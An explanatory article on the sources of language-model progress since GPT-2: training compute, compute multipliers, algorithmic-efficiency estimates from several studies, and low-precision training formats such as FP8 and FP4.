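# Where progress in language models has come from since 2019: computing power, systems engineering, algorithms, data and training phases

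## What counts as progress, and how can it be divided among its sources?

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chat assistants, coding agents and machine translators all use one. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write a reasonable passage on a familiar subject such as Brexit in about half of its attempts. Models have improved greatly since then. Developers have spent far more on training, bought faster chips, kept those chips busier, changed the design of the models and replaced the text they learn from. These changes happened at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed just by comparing a 2019 model with a 2026 one. To divide the credit, researchers need a common unit. Most use computation, measuring how much more arithmetic the old method would have needed to do equally well.

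### Training in outline, and GPT-2

Training begins with a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens that can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Radford, Wu and colleagues built GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens from single bytes by merging pairs that often appear side by side (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*).

The model itself is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain. They start out random. The model reads a passage and, at each position, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over all positions. A model that spreads its bets evenly over 50,257 tokens has a loss of ln 50,257, about 10.8. One that gives the right token a probability of one in ten every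 time has a loss of about 2.3. (Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the loss, so 10 in the second case.)

In the gradient step that follows, a backward pass through the same chain computes whether a slightly larger or smaller value of each parameter would lower the loss, and an optimizer moves each parameter a little in that direction. Each step of GPT-2's training covered 512 passages of up to 1,024 tokens, or about half a million predictions. The text itself supplies the correct answers, so no human has to mark them. The model also learns something of other tasks, because web pages contain worked examples of them. Radford and colleagues found English sentences alongside their French translations in the training data, and a model has to translate a little to predict such passages well.

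The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers. Radford and colleagues had run into quality problems with Common Crawl, a very large public archive of web pages, so they trained GPT-2 only on pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that they used the score as a sign that people found a page interesting or at least funny. After they removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, slightly over 8 million documents remained, or 40 gigabytes of text. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whose note Willison (2026) reproduces, puts the training cost at about $43,000, based on using 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour.

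### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run. For a language model the usual estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed, repeats included. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, shows where the 6 comes from. On the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, so 4 more. In a mixture of experts, a model that uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, N covers the active ones alone.

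Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware, as chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization, where utilization is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. If a developer runs 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) at 40% utilization, the run performs 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million, or about 10²⁴ FLOP. That would train a model of 17 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or one of 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion. Forty percent utilization is ordinary. Epoch AI puts large runs at 30 to 50%, and *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply in an online debate about algorithmic progress, lists values from 30% (Megatron-LM in 2019, on a single chip) to 55% (MegaScale in 2024, on 12,000 chips).

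The two ways of estimating training compute do not always agree. The GPT-2 paper does not report how many tokens were processed. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* adopts Karpathy's figure of 100 billion, or about ten passes through the text, which gives 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the first formula. But 32 TPUs, each with a peak of about 420 trillion operations a second, could have done 8 × 10²¹ operations in the week of training. Either the chips ran at 11% of peak or one of the inputs is wrong. The safest estimate is that GPT-2 took about 10²¹ FLOP, give or take a factor of a few. The imaginary run above is about a thousand times larger.

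### The compute multiplier

Training one recipe (a model design, a training method and a body of text) at several sizes gives a fairly smooth curve of performance against compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a primer, describes how the loss falls as a power law in compute over many orders of magnitude, which lets developers forecast a large run from smaller ones. A second recipe has its own curve, and the compute multiplier is the horizontal distance between the two curves.

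Suppose the old recipe scores 40 on a test with 10²¹ FLOP and 50 with 10²², so that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. The new recipe scores 43 with 10²¹ FLOP. To gain those 3 extra points, the old recipe would need 10 to the power 0.3, or about 2, times as much compute, so the multiplier is about 2. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter calls the product of the multiplier and the compute actually used "effective compute", which here is about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

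*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) introduced this quantity as the compute-equivalent gain. The definition requires both models to be trained as well as possible within their budgets, because a badly tuned baseline makes any new method look good. Often the comparison needs a larger model without the improvement, which nobody has trained, and in those cases the paper gives a lower bound. If a model with the improvement beats one trained with ten times the compute but without it, the gain is at least ten.

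In practice, the multiplier for a single change tends to be far smaller than 2. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) altered how a model encodes the position of each token by letting training adjust 32 numbers that designers normally fix by hand. It compared models from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, trained with and without the change. Curves drawn through the final losses of each design showed that the standard one needed about 7% more compute to match the altered one at the smallest size and 3.4% more at the largest. Because such curves need not be parallel, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function of compute. A gain is scale-dependent if it changes with the size of the run.

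### The accounting identity

The pieces now multiply together:

**effective compute = spending × peak operations per dollar × utilization × model multiplier × data multiplier**

The first three factors multiply to give training compute, and the last two convert it into the compute that the old model and old text would have needed for the same result. Suppose the 1,000 chips of the earlier example rent for $2 an hour each. The month then costs $1.44 million, and each dollar buys 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations at peak speed. At 40% utilization, the total is the same 10²⁴ FLOP as before. With a model multiplier of 2 and a data multiplier of 3, the old model and text would have needed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match the run.

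| Factor | What raises it | FLOP needed for a given result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | larger clusters, longer runs | no change |
| Peak operations per dollar | newer chips, number formats with fewer bits | no change |
| Utilization | faster communication between chips, better software | no change |
| Model multiplier | better architecture, optimizer and settings | falls |
| Data multiplier | better choice, cleaning and rewriting of text | falls |

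The middle rows are easy to put in the wrong category. If a chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, switching to 8 bits can halve the length of the run, but the model still has N parameters and still reads D tokens, so 6ND does not change. For this reason, Epoch AI does not adjust for number format when it counts FLOP. Similarly, an engineer who raises utilization from 40 to 50% shortens the 30-day run to 24 days without changing its FLOP. The peak and the utilization must refer to the same format. For instance, the 39% in the utilization list for Meta's Llama 4 is a "BF16-equivalent" figure, measured against the chip's 16-bit speed.

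Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, draws the line elsewhere. He has described a compute multiplier of 2 as anything that gets a model to 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, and he includes better ways of running the model on the hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which quotes him, suggests that this may count some gains twice. Suppose a company has 60% utilization, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the chips now wait for one another. Months of engineering then bring it back to 60%. That is a real improvement by a factor of 1.5, but it only restores the original utilization. The extra chips are already counted under spending, so multiplying by 1.5 as well makes the total too large. The author reports having no experience training language models, but the arithmetic is sound.

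The identity can be applied to GPT-2. By January 2026 Karpathy could beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a collection of 22 tests, for about $73, using a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips for three hours. The result is roughly the same and spending has fallen about 600-fold, so the other four factors together must have risen 600-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests 6 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for optimizations that don't change the FLOP count, 5 for the learning algorithm and 8 for the text. These are guesses whose product happens to match the known total. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses better-documented quantities for an earlier reproduction, which cost $672 in 2024. It attributes a factor of about 10 to hardware and about 3 to fewer FLOP, which leaves roughly 2.25 for utilization and the like. By its own estimate, the inputs could be off by a factor of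 four, in which case utilization and the like may have contributed nothing.

Even if each factor were measured perfectly, multiplying them together would still be an assumption. Gundlach and colleagues measured several model improvements one at a time on small models, and the product of the separate gains was 21.7. When they combined all the changes, the gain was 7.9. Growth rates are similarly uncertain. Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that software, meaning the last two factors, improves several-fold a year, but with an enormous margin of error. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year.

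### What the identity leaves out

An efficiency multiplier can be calculated only when a point on the old curve matches the new result, and for some changes there is no such point. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, training on human preferences, tool use and image handling in a separate group of changes that can't properly be expressed as efficiency. The 2023 paper on compute-equivalent gain did convert some improvements of this kind into FLOP, by estimating how much larger a plain model would have to be to score as well on a particular benchmark. The conversion works for that benchmark, but it is less convincing as a description of a model that can now do something its predecessor could not do at any affordable size. Developers also publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to fit a trend.

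The results of post-training still depend on pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared checkpoints of differing quality and found that those with a lower pre-training loss reached a higher ceiling under reinforcement learning (a fit on the loss accounts for 90% of the variation in the ceiling). The paper describes a training recipe by its model size, pre-training tokens and reinforcement-learning compute. It finds that extra pre-training helps more when the total budget is small, and that reinforcement learning should get a growing share as the budget rises. Effective compute in pre-training is therefore an important input to the final model's ability, but two models with the same value of it can differ a great deal.

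The identity also misses work that makes a larger run possible. As models, clusters and passages grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out, and training becomes too slow. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on small models, argues that much research on model design has gone into pushing back these limits, and that such work matters more than its measured multiplier suggests. A stabilizing change may show a multiplier close to 1 at sizes the old design could handle, but the multiplier is undefined at sizes where the old design fails to train. For example, in the original design of the Transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2 and its successors, memory demands grow with the length of the passage until the chips spend almost all their time waiting. Later designs removed most of that burden. One could count this as better utilization, but the practical effect was that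 models could read long documents.

### Loss or benchmark

The natural measure of performance for the vertical axis is loss on held-out text, which the model has not seen in training. It comes directly from training and is precise. When Karypis and colleagues repeated one of their comparisons with three random starting points, the two designs' losses differed by only 0.0066, but that was three to seven times the spread between repeats.

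Loss is a poor measure of progress when models are trained on different kinds of text. If one model is trained on textbooks and another on forum posts, the second will have the lower loss on a test of forum posts, whatever else it can do, because its training text resembles the test. If each model is tested on held-out text of its own kind instead, the one with the more repetitive text will have the lower loss because that text is easier to predict. GPT-2's results show a mild form of this problem. It beat the previous best on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without any training on them, but on the eighth, the One Billion Word Benchmark, its perplexity was 42, worse than the previous best of 22. Radford and colleagues attributed this partly to the dataset's shuffled sentences, which remove the longer context that GPT-2 relies on.

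Comparing datasets therefore requires testing what the models trained on them can do. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* uses OLMES, an average over ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. The differences can be large. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia runs in which models of 8 billion parameters averaged 60.1, 57.0 or 53.2 on ten tasks, depending only on which of three public web collections supplied their trillion training tokens. That spread is wider than the gain from the new model component the paper proposes, so its authors train all 64 of their models on the same text.

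Benchmarks are noisy and biased measures of progress. Developers can tune models to a popular test, and a test no longer separates models once they all score near the top. A benchmark also favours training text that resembles its questions. The Pile, a 2020 collection rich in patents, legal opinions, scientific papers and code, did worse in the OLMES experiment than a copy of GPT-2's Reddit-linked text, most likely because OLMES questions are written in ordinary English web prose. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* raises the same doubt about FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that looks very efficient on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, but may just be close to what that test rewards.

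Benchmarks and loss can also rank the same models differently. In the OLMES experiment, the design of GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, scored below that of GPT-2 at the largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, although it had a lower loss on held-out text. A model multiplier from loss curves and a data multiplier from benchmark scores are both ratios of FLOP, but multiplying them can mislead because they measure progress towards different things.

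## How much of the gain came from computing power alone?

Estimates of how much training compute has grown since GPT-2 rely on guesses about runs that companies keep secret, though they don't depend on whether progress is measured by loss or benchmarks. If the largest runs had grown from GPT-2's 10²¹ FLOP at Epoch AI's rate of fivefold a year, they would now be about 200,000 times larger, near 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Estimates for single models vary widely around that level. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 without stating its size, a reader's comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use a figure twenty times higher, 4 ×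 10²⁷, from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, so growth may also have slowed. A few times 10²⁶ FLOP is a reasonable guess for the largest runs today, though it could be too low by a factor of ten.

Part of that increase came from chips becoming cheaper per operation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in operations per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, using Epoch AI's figures. If compute grows fivefold a year, bigger budgets and better utilization have to supply the remaining factor of 3.8. Because these factors multiply, their shares depend on their logarithms, and log 1.3 is about 16% of log 5, so cheaper hardware accounts for roughly a sixth of the growth. Over the seven and a half years since GPT-2, that amounts to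 a factor of 7, which leaves about 28,000 for spending and utilization. Multiplying GPT-2's $43,000 by 28,000 gives $1.2 billion for a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If utilization rose from the 11% calculated for GPT-2 to an ordinary 40%, the cost falls to about $330 million, but higher spending still accounts for most of the growth in compute.

### The 2024 estimate

Researchers first compared the contributions of compute and algorithms in image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain from algorithms, to get a combined gain of 7.5 million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplied about four-fifths of that gain. According to the paper, the 25-fold figure is probably not typical of AI in general.

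Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, made the comparison for language models released between 2012 and 2023. They gathered more than 400 from about 200 papers and kept the 231 for which they knew the release date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the perplexity on one of three standard collections, two from Wikipedia and one of older annotated text. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data:

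L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

The loss L falls as the number of parameters N or training tokens D increases, and the exponents α and β set how fast. A further assumption is that each parameter and each token becomes more effective at a constant yearly rate. For example, a million tokens in 2020 might reduce the loss as much as three million in 2018. The fit gives the exponents and yearly rates that best reproduce the losses of all the models.

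The doubling time for the effectiveness of data is then (β_year/β)⁻¹ × ln 2, where β_year is how fast the data term shrinks each year with D held fixed. The doubling time for parameters is calculated the same way. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the two growth rates add. If parameters doubled in effectiveness every 24 months and data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

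Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), about a 2.7-fold reduction each year. They tried some 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a median of 7.8 months with a wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6. The switch from earlier designs to the Transformer by itself reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (3.3 to 46).

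At the central rate, algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 would have produced a 22,000-fold gain. Physical compute doubled every six months and grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed 58% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues warn that no pair of models in their data shows a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold.

These are shares of the growth in effective compute. The fall in perplexity is harder to divide, because the benefit of one factor depends on how much there is of the other. Ho and colleagues used a Shapley division, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Suppose an old recipe with a small budget scores 20 on a test. A large budget alone would raise the score to 50, a new recipe alone would raise it to 30, and both together would raise it to 80. If the budget comes first, it adds 30 points and the recipe then adds 30. If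 the recipe comes first, it adds 10 and the budget then adds 50. The Shapley division averages the two orders, so the budget gets 40 of the 60 points and the recipe gets 20.

Ho and colleagues had four factors (parameters, data, and the effectiveness of each), which can be changed in 24 different orders. Extra parameters and data account for 95% of the improvement from an early Transformer of 2018 to GPT-2, and 87% of the improvement from the same Transformer to Gopher, a large DeepMind model of 2021. They account for only 59% of the improvement from a recurrent network of 2012 to a better one of 2016, when budgets were small and designs were changing quickly. The paper therefore summarizes the share of the gain that came from scaling as 60 to 95%.

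Two of the four scores in the toy example are for models that somebody would have to train specially, as are most of the combinations in the real division. For example, nobody trained a 2012 network with as much computing power as GPT-3 used. The formula estimates these missing scores, so the percentages are only as good as the fit. They also cover only pre-training and combine the gains from better text with those from better use of text. Gundlach and colleagues have since traced most of the algorithmic gain to a few changes that help mainly in large training runs, a pattern that a single fixed rate doesn't capture.

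### The selection-bias objection

This method calculates the yearly rate of progress by dividing how much models improve each year at a fixed size by the slope, which is how much they improve as they get bigger. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the data may give the wrong slope. The formula treats all models from a given year as equally well designed, although some companies have better methods. Companies also choose the size of a run after seeing how well their methods work in smaller runs.

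Suppose one company has better algorithms than a rival and reaches the same loss with a tenth of the text. Comparing only these two models would suggest that ten times more data achieves nothing. A trend fitted to such models underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much of the later improvement to the passage of time, which is used as a proxy for better algorithms. The opposite error is just as easy to make if the companies with the best algorithms also have the most data, because the fit then overestimates the effect of data and underestimates that of algorithms.

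Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates. With a true improvement of 45% a year, the method gave 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions against taking the exact figures seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed quality varies between companies.

Some evidence suggests that compute's share of the gain was larger than Ho and colleagues calculated. Experiments that change only the amount of data put β at about 0.37, whereas the 2024 fit put it near 0.04. If the experiments are right and nothing else differs, algorithmic progress was about nine times slower than reported, and the halving time was over six years instead of eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap in β to the scale of the models in their data.

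### Frontier models and small models

Mertens and colleagues deal with part of this objection by giving each major developer a term of its own. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The sample is less varied than it looks, as 770 models on its main source, a public leaderboard, share just 211 base models. They turned each score into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, so that 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. They then fitted

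log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period term + developer term + remainder

Ten times more compute therefore adds 0.79. The period term covers what everybody learned, the developer term covers what one company does better than others, and the remainder is specific to the individual model.

Dividing any term by 0.79 gives its equivalent in powers of ten of compute. The last of the three periods has a term of 0.69 relative to the first, and 10 to the power 0.69/0.79 is 7.5, so a score that took 7.5 units of compute in early 2023 took one unit in late 2024. If the improvement was steady, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 3.5 each year. But the middle period already has a term of 0.70, so the fit shows no shared gain between the second and third periods, and the improvement does not look steady.

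To see what raised the top score, Mertens and colleagues compared GPT-4.5, which scored 85%, with Llama 2 70B, which scored 30% and was the best model of the first period in their data. They also compared the first model from a major developer to reach 15% with the smallest one to reach it later.

| Change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
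| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, rounded | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise in scores. The claim that compute explains 80 to 90% of frontier performance comes from a different measure, its share of each model's score, which is 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. A third measure is how much of the difference in scores between models compute explains. Across all 809 models, that is only 32%, because small models from different companies vary so much.

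The headline figure reflects about 5,000-fold growth in compute over 19 months, whereas growth of fivefold a year would have produced a 13-fold increase. One reason for the gap is that Llama 2 70B was not a frontier model in 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 months earlier, so the comparison starts with a good open model and ends with the largest closed one.

The other reason is the compute estimate for GPT-4.5. The −1.3 in the table means that the model scored far below what would be expected from 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the true figure is 2 × 10²⁶, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 1.9 and the −1.3 shrinks to −0.3. Compute would still account for about three-quarters of the rise, which is more believable than over 100%.

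Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates and report that scaling remains the main driver. The top model is then DeepSeek-V3, which they put at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the result of applying 6ND to all of its 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so the run took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times as much as Llama 2 70B. With the same coefficient of 0.79, compute adds 0.5 to the log-odds instead of 1.5, while the scores of the two models imply a rise of 1.8. The table for this check also prints a total of 2.5, although its parts add up to 1.2. Correcting the data would change the coefficient too, but the repeat analysis gives little support to the claim that scaling is the main driver. The same overcount may explain why DeepSeek ranks as the least efficient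 of the major developers. Its estimated efficiency is 2.3 times that of small developers, compared with 60 times for Microsoft.

This estimate also depends on the slope. When Mertens and colleagues fit only the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times more compute adds 0.47, and the term for the last period is 0.80. By the same conversion, shared progress was equivalent to about 50 times more compute for these models, instead of 7.5 times.

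The right-hand column of the table shows how the computing power needed to reach a given score has fallen. Google's Flan-UL2 took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to reach 16.6%, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached 18% with 2.5 × 10²¹, which is 50 times less. Shared progress and the developer's own methods contributed about equally to this reduction. With small developers included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold. However, Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model of 15 billion parameters and training what was left on the larger model's outputs, and the 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP covers only that last step. A company that already owns the large model can make the small one with little extra computing power, but a newcomer would have to train the large model first.

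### Newer estimates of the yearly rate

Most benchmarks stay useful for only a year or two, which makes long trends hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, that a model scores 50% when the two are equal, and that its score rises along an S-shaped curve as C increases relative to D. Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models, the paper places GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

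Compute can be separated from software by writing a model's capability as C = k ln F + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of the recipe. The value of k comes from three families that Meta trained at several sizes (the first Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1). Each family used one recipe, which avoids the selection problem, and the average k is 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, a developer needs about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. But this estimate rests on only three families of four models each. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

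MIRI's method does not require estimating how much scores rise with compute. For each level of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it finds the models that reached the level with less compute than any before them, and fits a line to their compute over time. Across twelve levels, the compute needed fell by between 2-fold and 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16 and a weighted mean of 57. The lines often rest on very few models. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with a fifth of the compute, which implies a rate of 5¹², or 244 million-fold a year. The author expects a 20-fold yearly reduction, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. This estimate is for the compute others need to repeat a result. They can train on a stronger model's outputs, which the first company to reach that level cannot do.

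| Source | Evidence | Yearly reduction in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss of 231 models, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5–64× on updated data |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, shared progress only | about 3.5× | none given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 linked benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | catch-up on one index, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) | 2–200× for the coming year |
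| Epoch AI | judgement, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

The newsletter's 10× is a best guess that its author says might change from one day to the next. Other writers still use lower figures. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates, giving half the weight to falling prices for running models, and arrived at about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The growth rates in the four estimates differ by a factor of ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites as a good sign that three other figures agree on a halving time of six to eight months, but one is based on the loss in pre-training, another on the price of running open models, and the third is Amodei's guess about his industry.

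Tuning to popular tests can inflate all these rates, and so can test questions that leak into the training text. When Mertens and colleagues ran the same regression on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, the shared gain was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Within the major developers, the most efficient tenth of models were at least 186 times better at turning compute into a score than the least efficient tenth, against 41 times on MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. Epoch AI's author thinks that allowing for targeting should lower the estimates only slightly, since models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks. As a check, he compares gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took the same training compute and did much worse on MMLU, an older exam. That comparison suggests that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a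 factor of 2 to 5 each year.

The split between software and compute is also more even on the linked scale than in the regression on MMLU-Pro. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, and with compute held fixed, software would have added about 0.3 (range 0.1 to 0.5). A fivefold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, so software and compute each supplied about half of the gain. Tadepalli cites a similar split for the length of task that models can complete, with 46% from software and the rest from compute.

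Much of the difference comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that raised the frontier on the linked scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Mertens and colleagues left these models out. When they added ten back, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier, but by a smaller margin. Reasoning models also use compute for extra training and for the longer time they spend on each answer, and little of it appears in published training totals. Some of the gain attributed to software in these estimates therefore comes from uncounted computing power.

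## How does lower-precision arithmetic make training cheaper?

Developers can also make a chip do more arithmetic per second by writing each number with fewer bits. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip, and shorter numbers take less time to fetch from memory. Training finishes sooner, but too much rounding error can leave the model with a higher loss or make training fail.

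### Range and precision

A floating-point number is a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some hold an exponent, and the rest hold the mantissa, the digits that follow a leading 1:

value = ± 1.mantissa × 2^exponent

The number 6, for example, is 1.5 × 2². Each extra exponent bit widens the range of sizes the format can hold, and each extra mantissa bit halves the gap between neighbouring values. Engineers write a format with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits as E4M3.

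| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

FP16 and BF16 take the same space, but BF16 gives up precision to get the full range of FP32.

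### From 32 bits to 8

For years, researchers trained neural networks in FP32. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 Training* (Hu, Luschi and Balanca, 2025), training moved to FP16 in 2016, FP8 in 2022 and FP4 in 2025, each time with a new generation of hardware.

Mixed precision made FP16 usable by running the forward and backward passes in 16 bits while the optimizer keeps a master copy of the parameters in FP32. Suppose a parameter equals 1 and each step should raise it by 0.0001. FP16 would round the sum back to 1 after every step, because the next FP16 value above 1 is about 1.001. In FP32 the small updates add up. FP16 also turns gradients below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ into zero, so developers multiplied the loss by a large constant before the backward pass and divided the gradients by it afterwards. Nvidia trained its 8.3-billion-parameter Megatron-LM this way in 2019. BF16 has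 enough range to make this scaling unnecessary, and DeepMind used it for Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model of 2021. BF16 has since become the usual format for large runs.

Nvidia's Hopper chips added hardware support for FP8, and DeepSeek-V3 showed in December 2024 that a very large training run could do most of its arithmetic in FP8. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared FP8 with BF16 directly by continuing to train an existing 1.5-billion-parameter model for 160 billion tokens in each format. The two loss curves were nearly identical. After further training on example answers, the scores on four reasoning tests differed by 0.1 to 2.5 points, with each format ahead on some tests. This is weaker evidence than DeepSeek-V3's, because continuing to train a finished model is easier than training one from random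 weights.

### Block scaling

An FP4 number can only be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. The numbers inside a model can be far larger or smaller than these, so FP4 formats split each matrix into short blocks and store one scale factor for each block. The scale is the largest absolute value in the block divided by 6. The chip divides each value by the scale and rounds the result to the nearest FP4 number, then multiplies by the scale when it needs to recover the approximate original value.

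In a block of six values whose largest is an outlier of 1.20, the scale is 1.20 / 6 = 0.2. If the outlier had fallen into a neighbouring block, the largest value would be 0.30 and the scale would be 0.30 / 6 = 0.05.

| Original value | Divided by 0.2 | Rounded to FP4 | Recovered value | Recovered value without the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| −0.04 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
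| 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.20 | 6 | 6 | 1.20 | – |

One large value has erased two small ones. Shorter blocks limit the damage, because fewer values share a block with each outlier.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips support two such formats. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses blocks of 32 values and an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, uses blocks of 16 and an E4M3 scale, which can also take values between powers of two. E4M3 covers a narrower range, so NVFP4 adds one FP32 scale for the whole matrix. Including scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per value and NVFP4 takes 4.5. In the example, MXFP4 would have to round the scale up from 0.2 to 0.25. Dividing the outlier by 0.25 would give 4.8, which would round to 4 and decode to 1.0, an error of one sixth.

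In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens three times, once each in BF16, MXFP4 and NVFP4. The final training loss was about 2.5% higher with MXFP4 than with BF16, and about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4.

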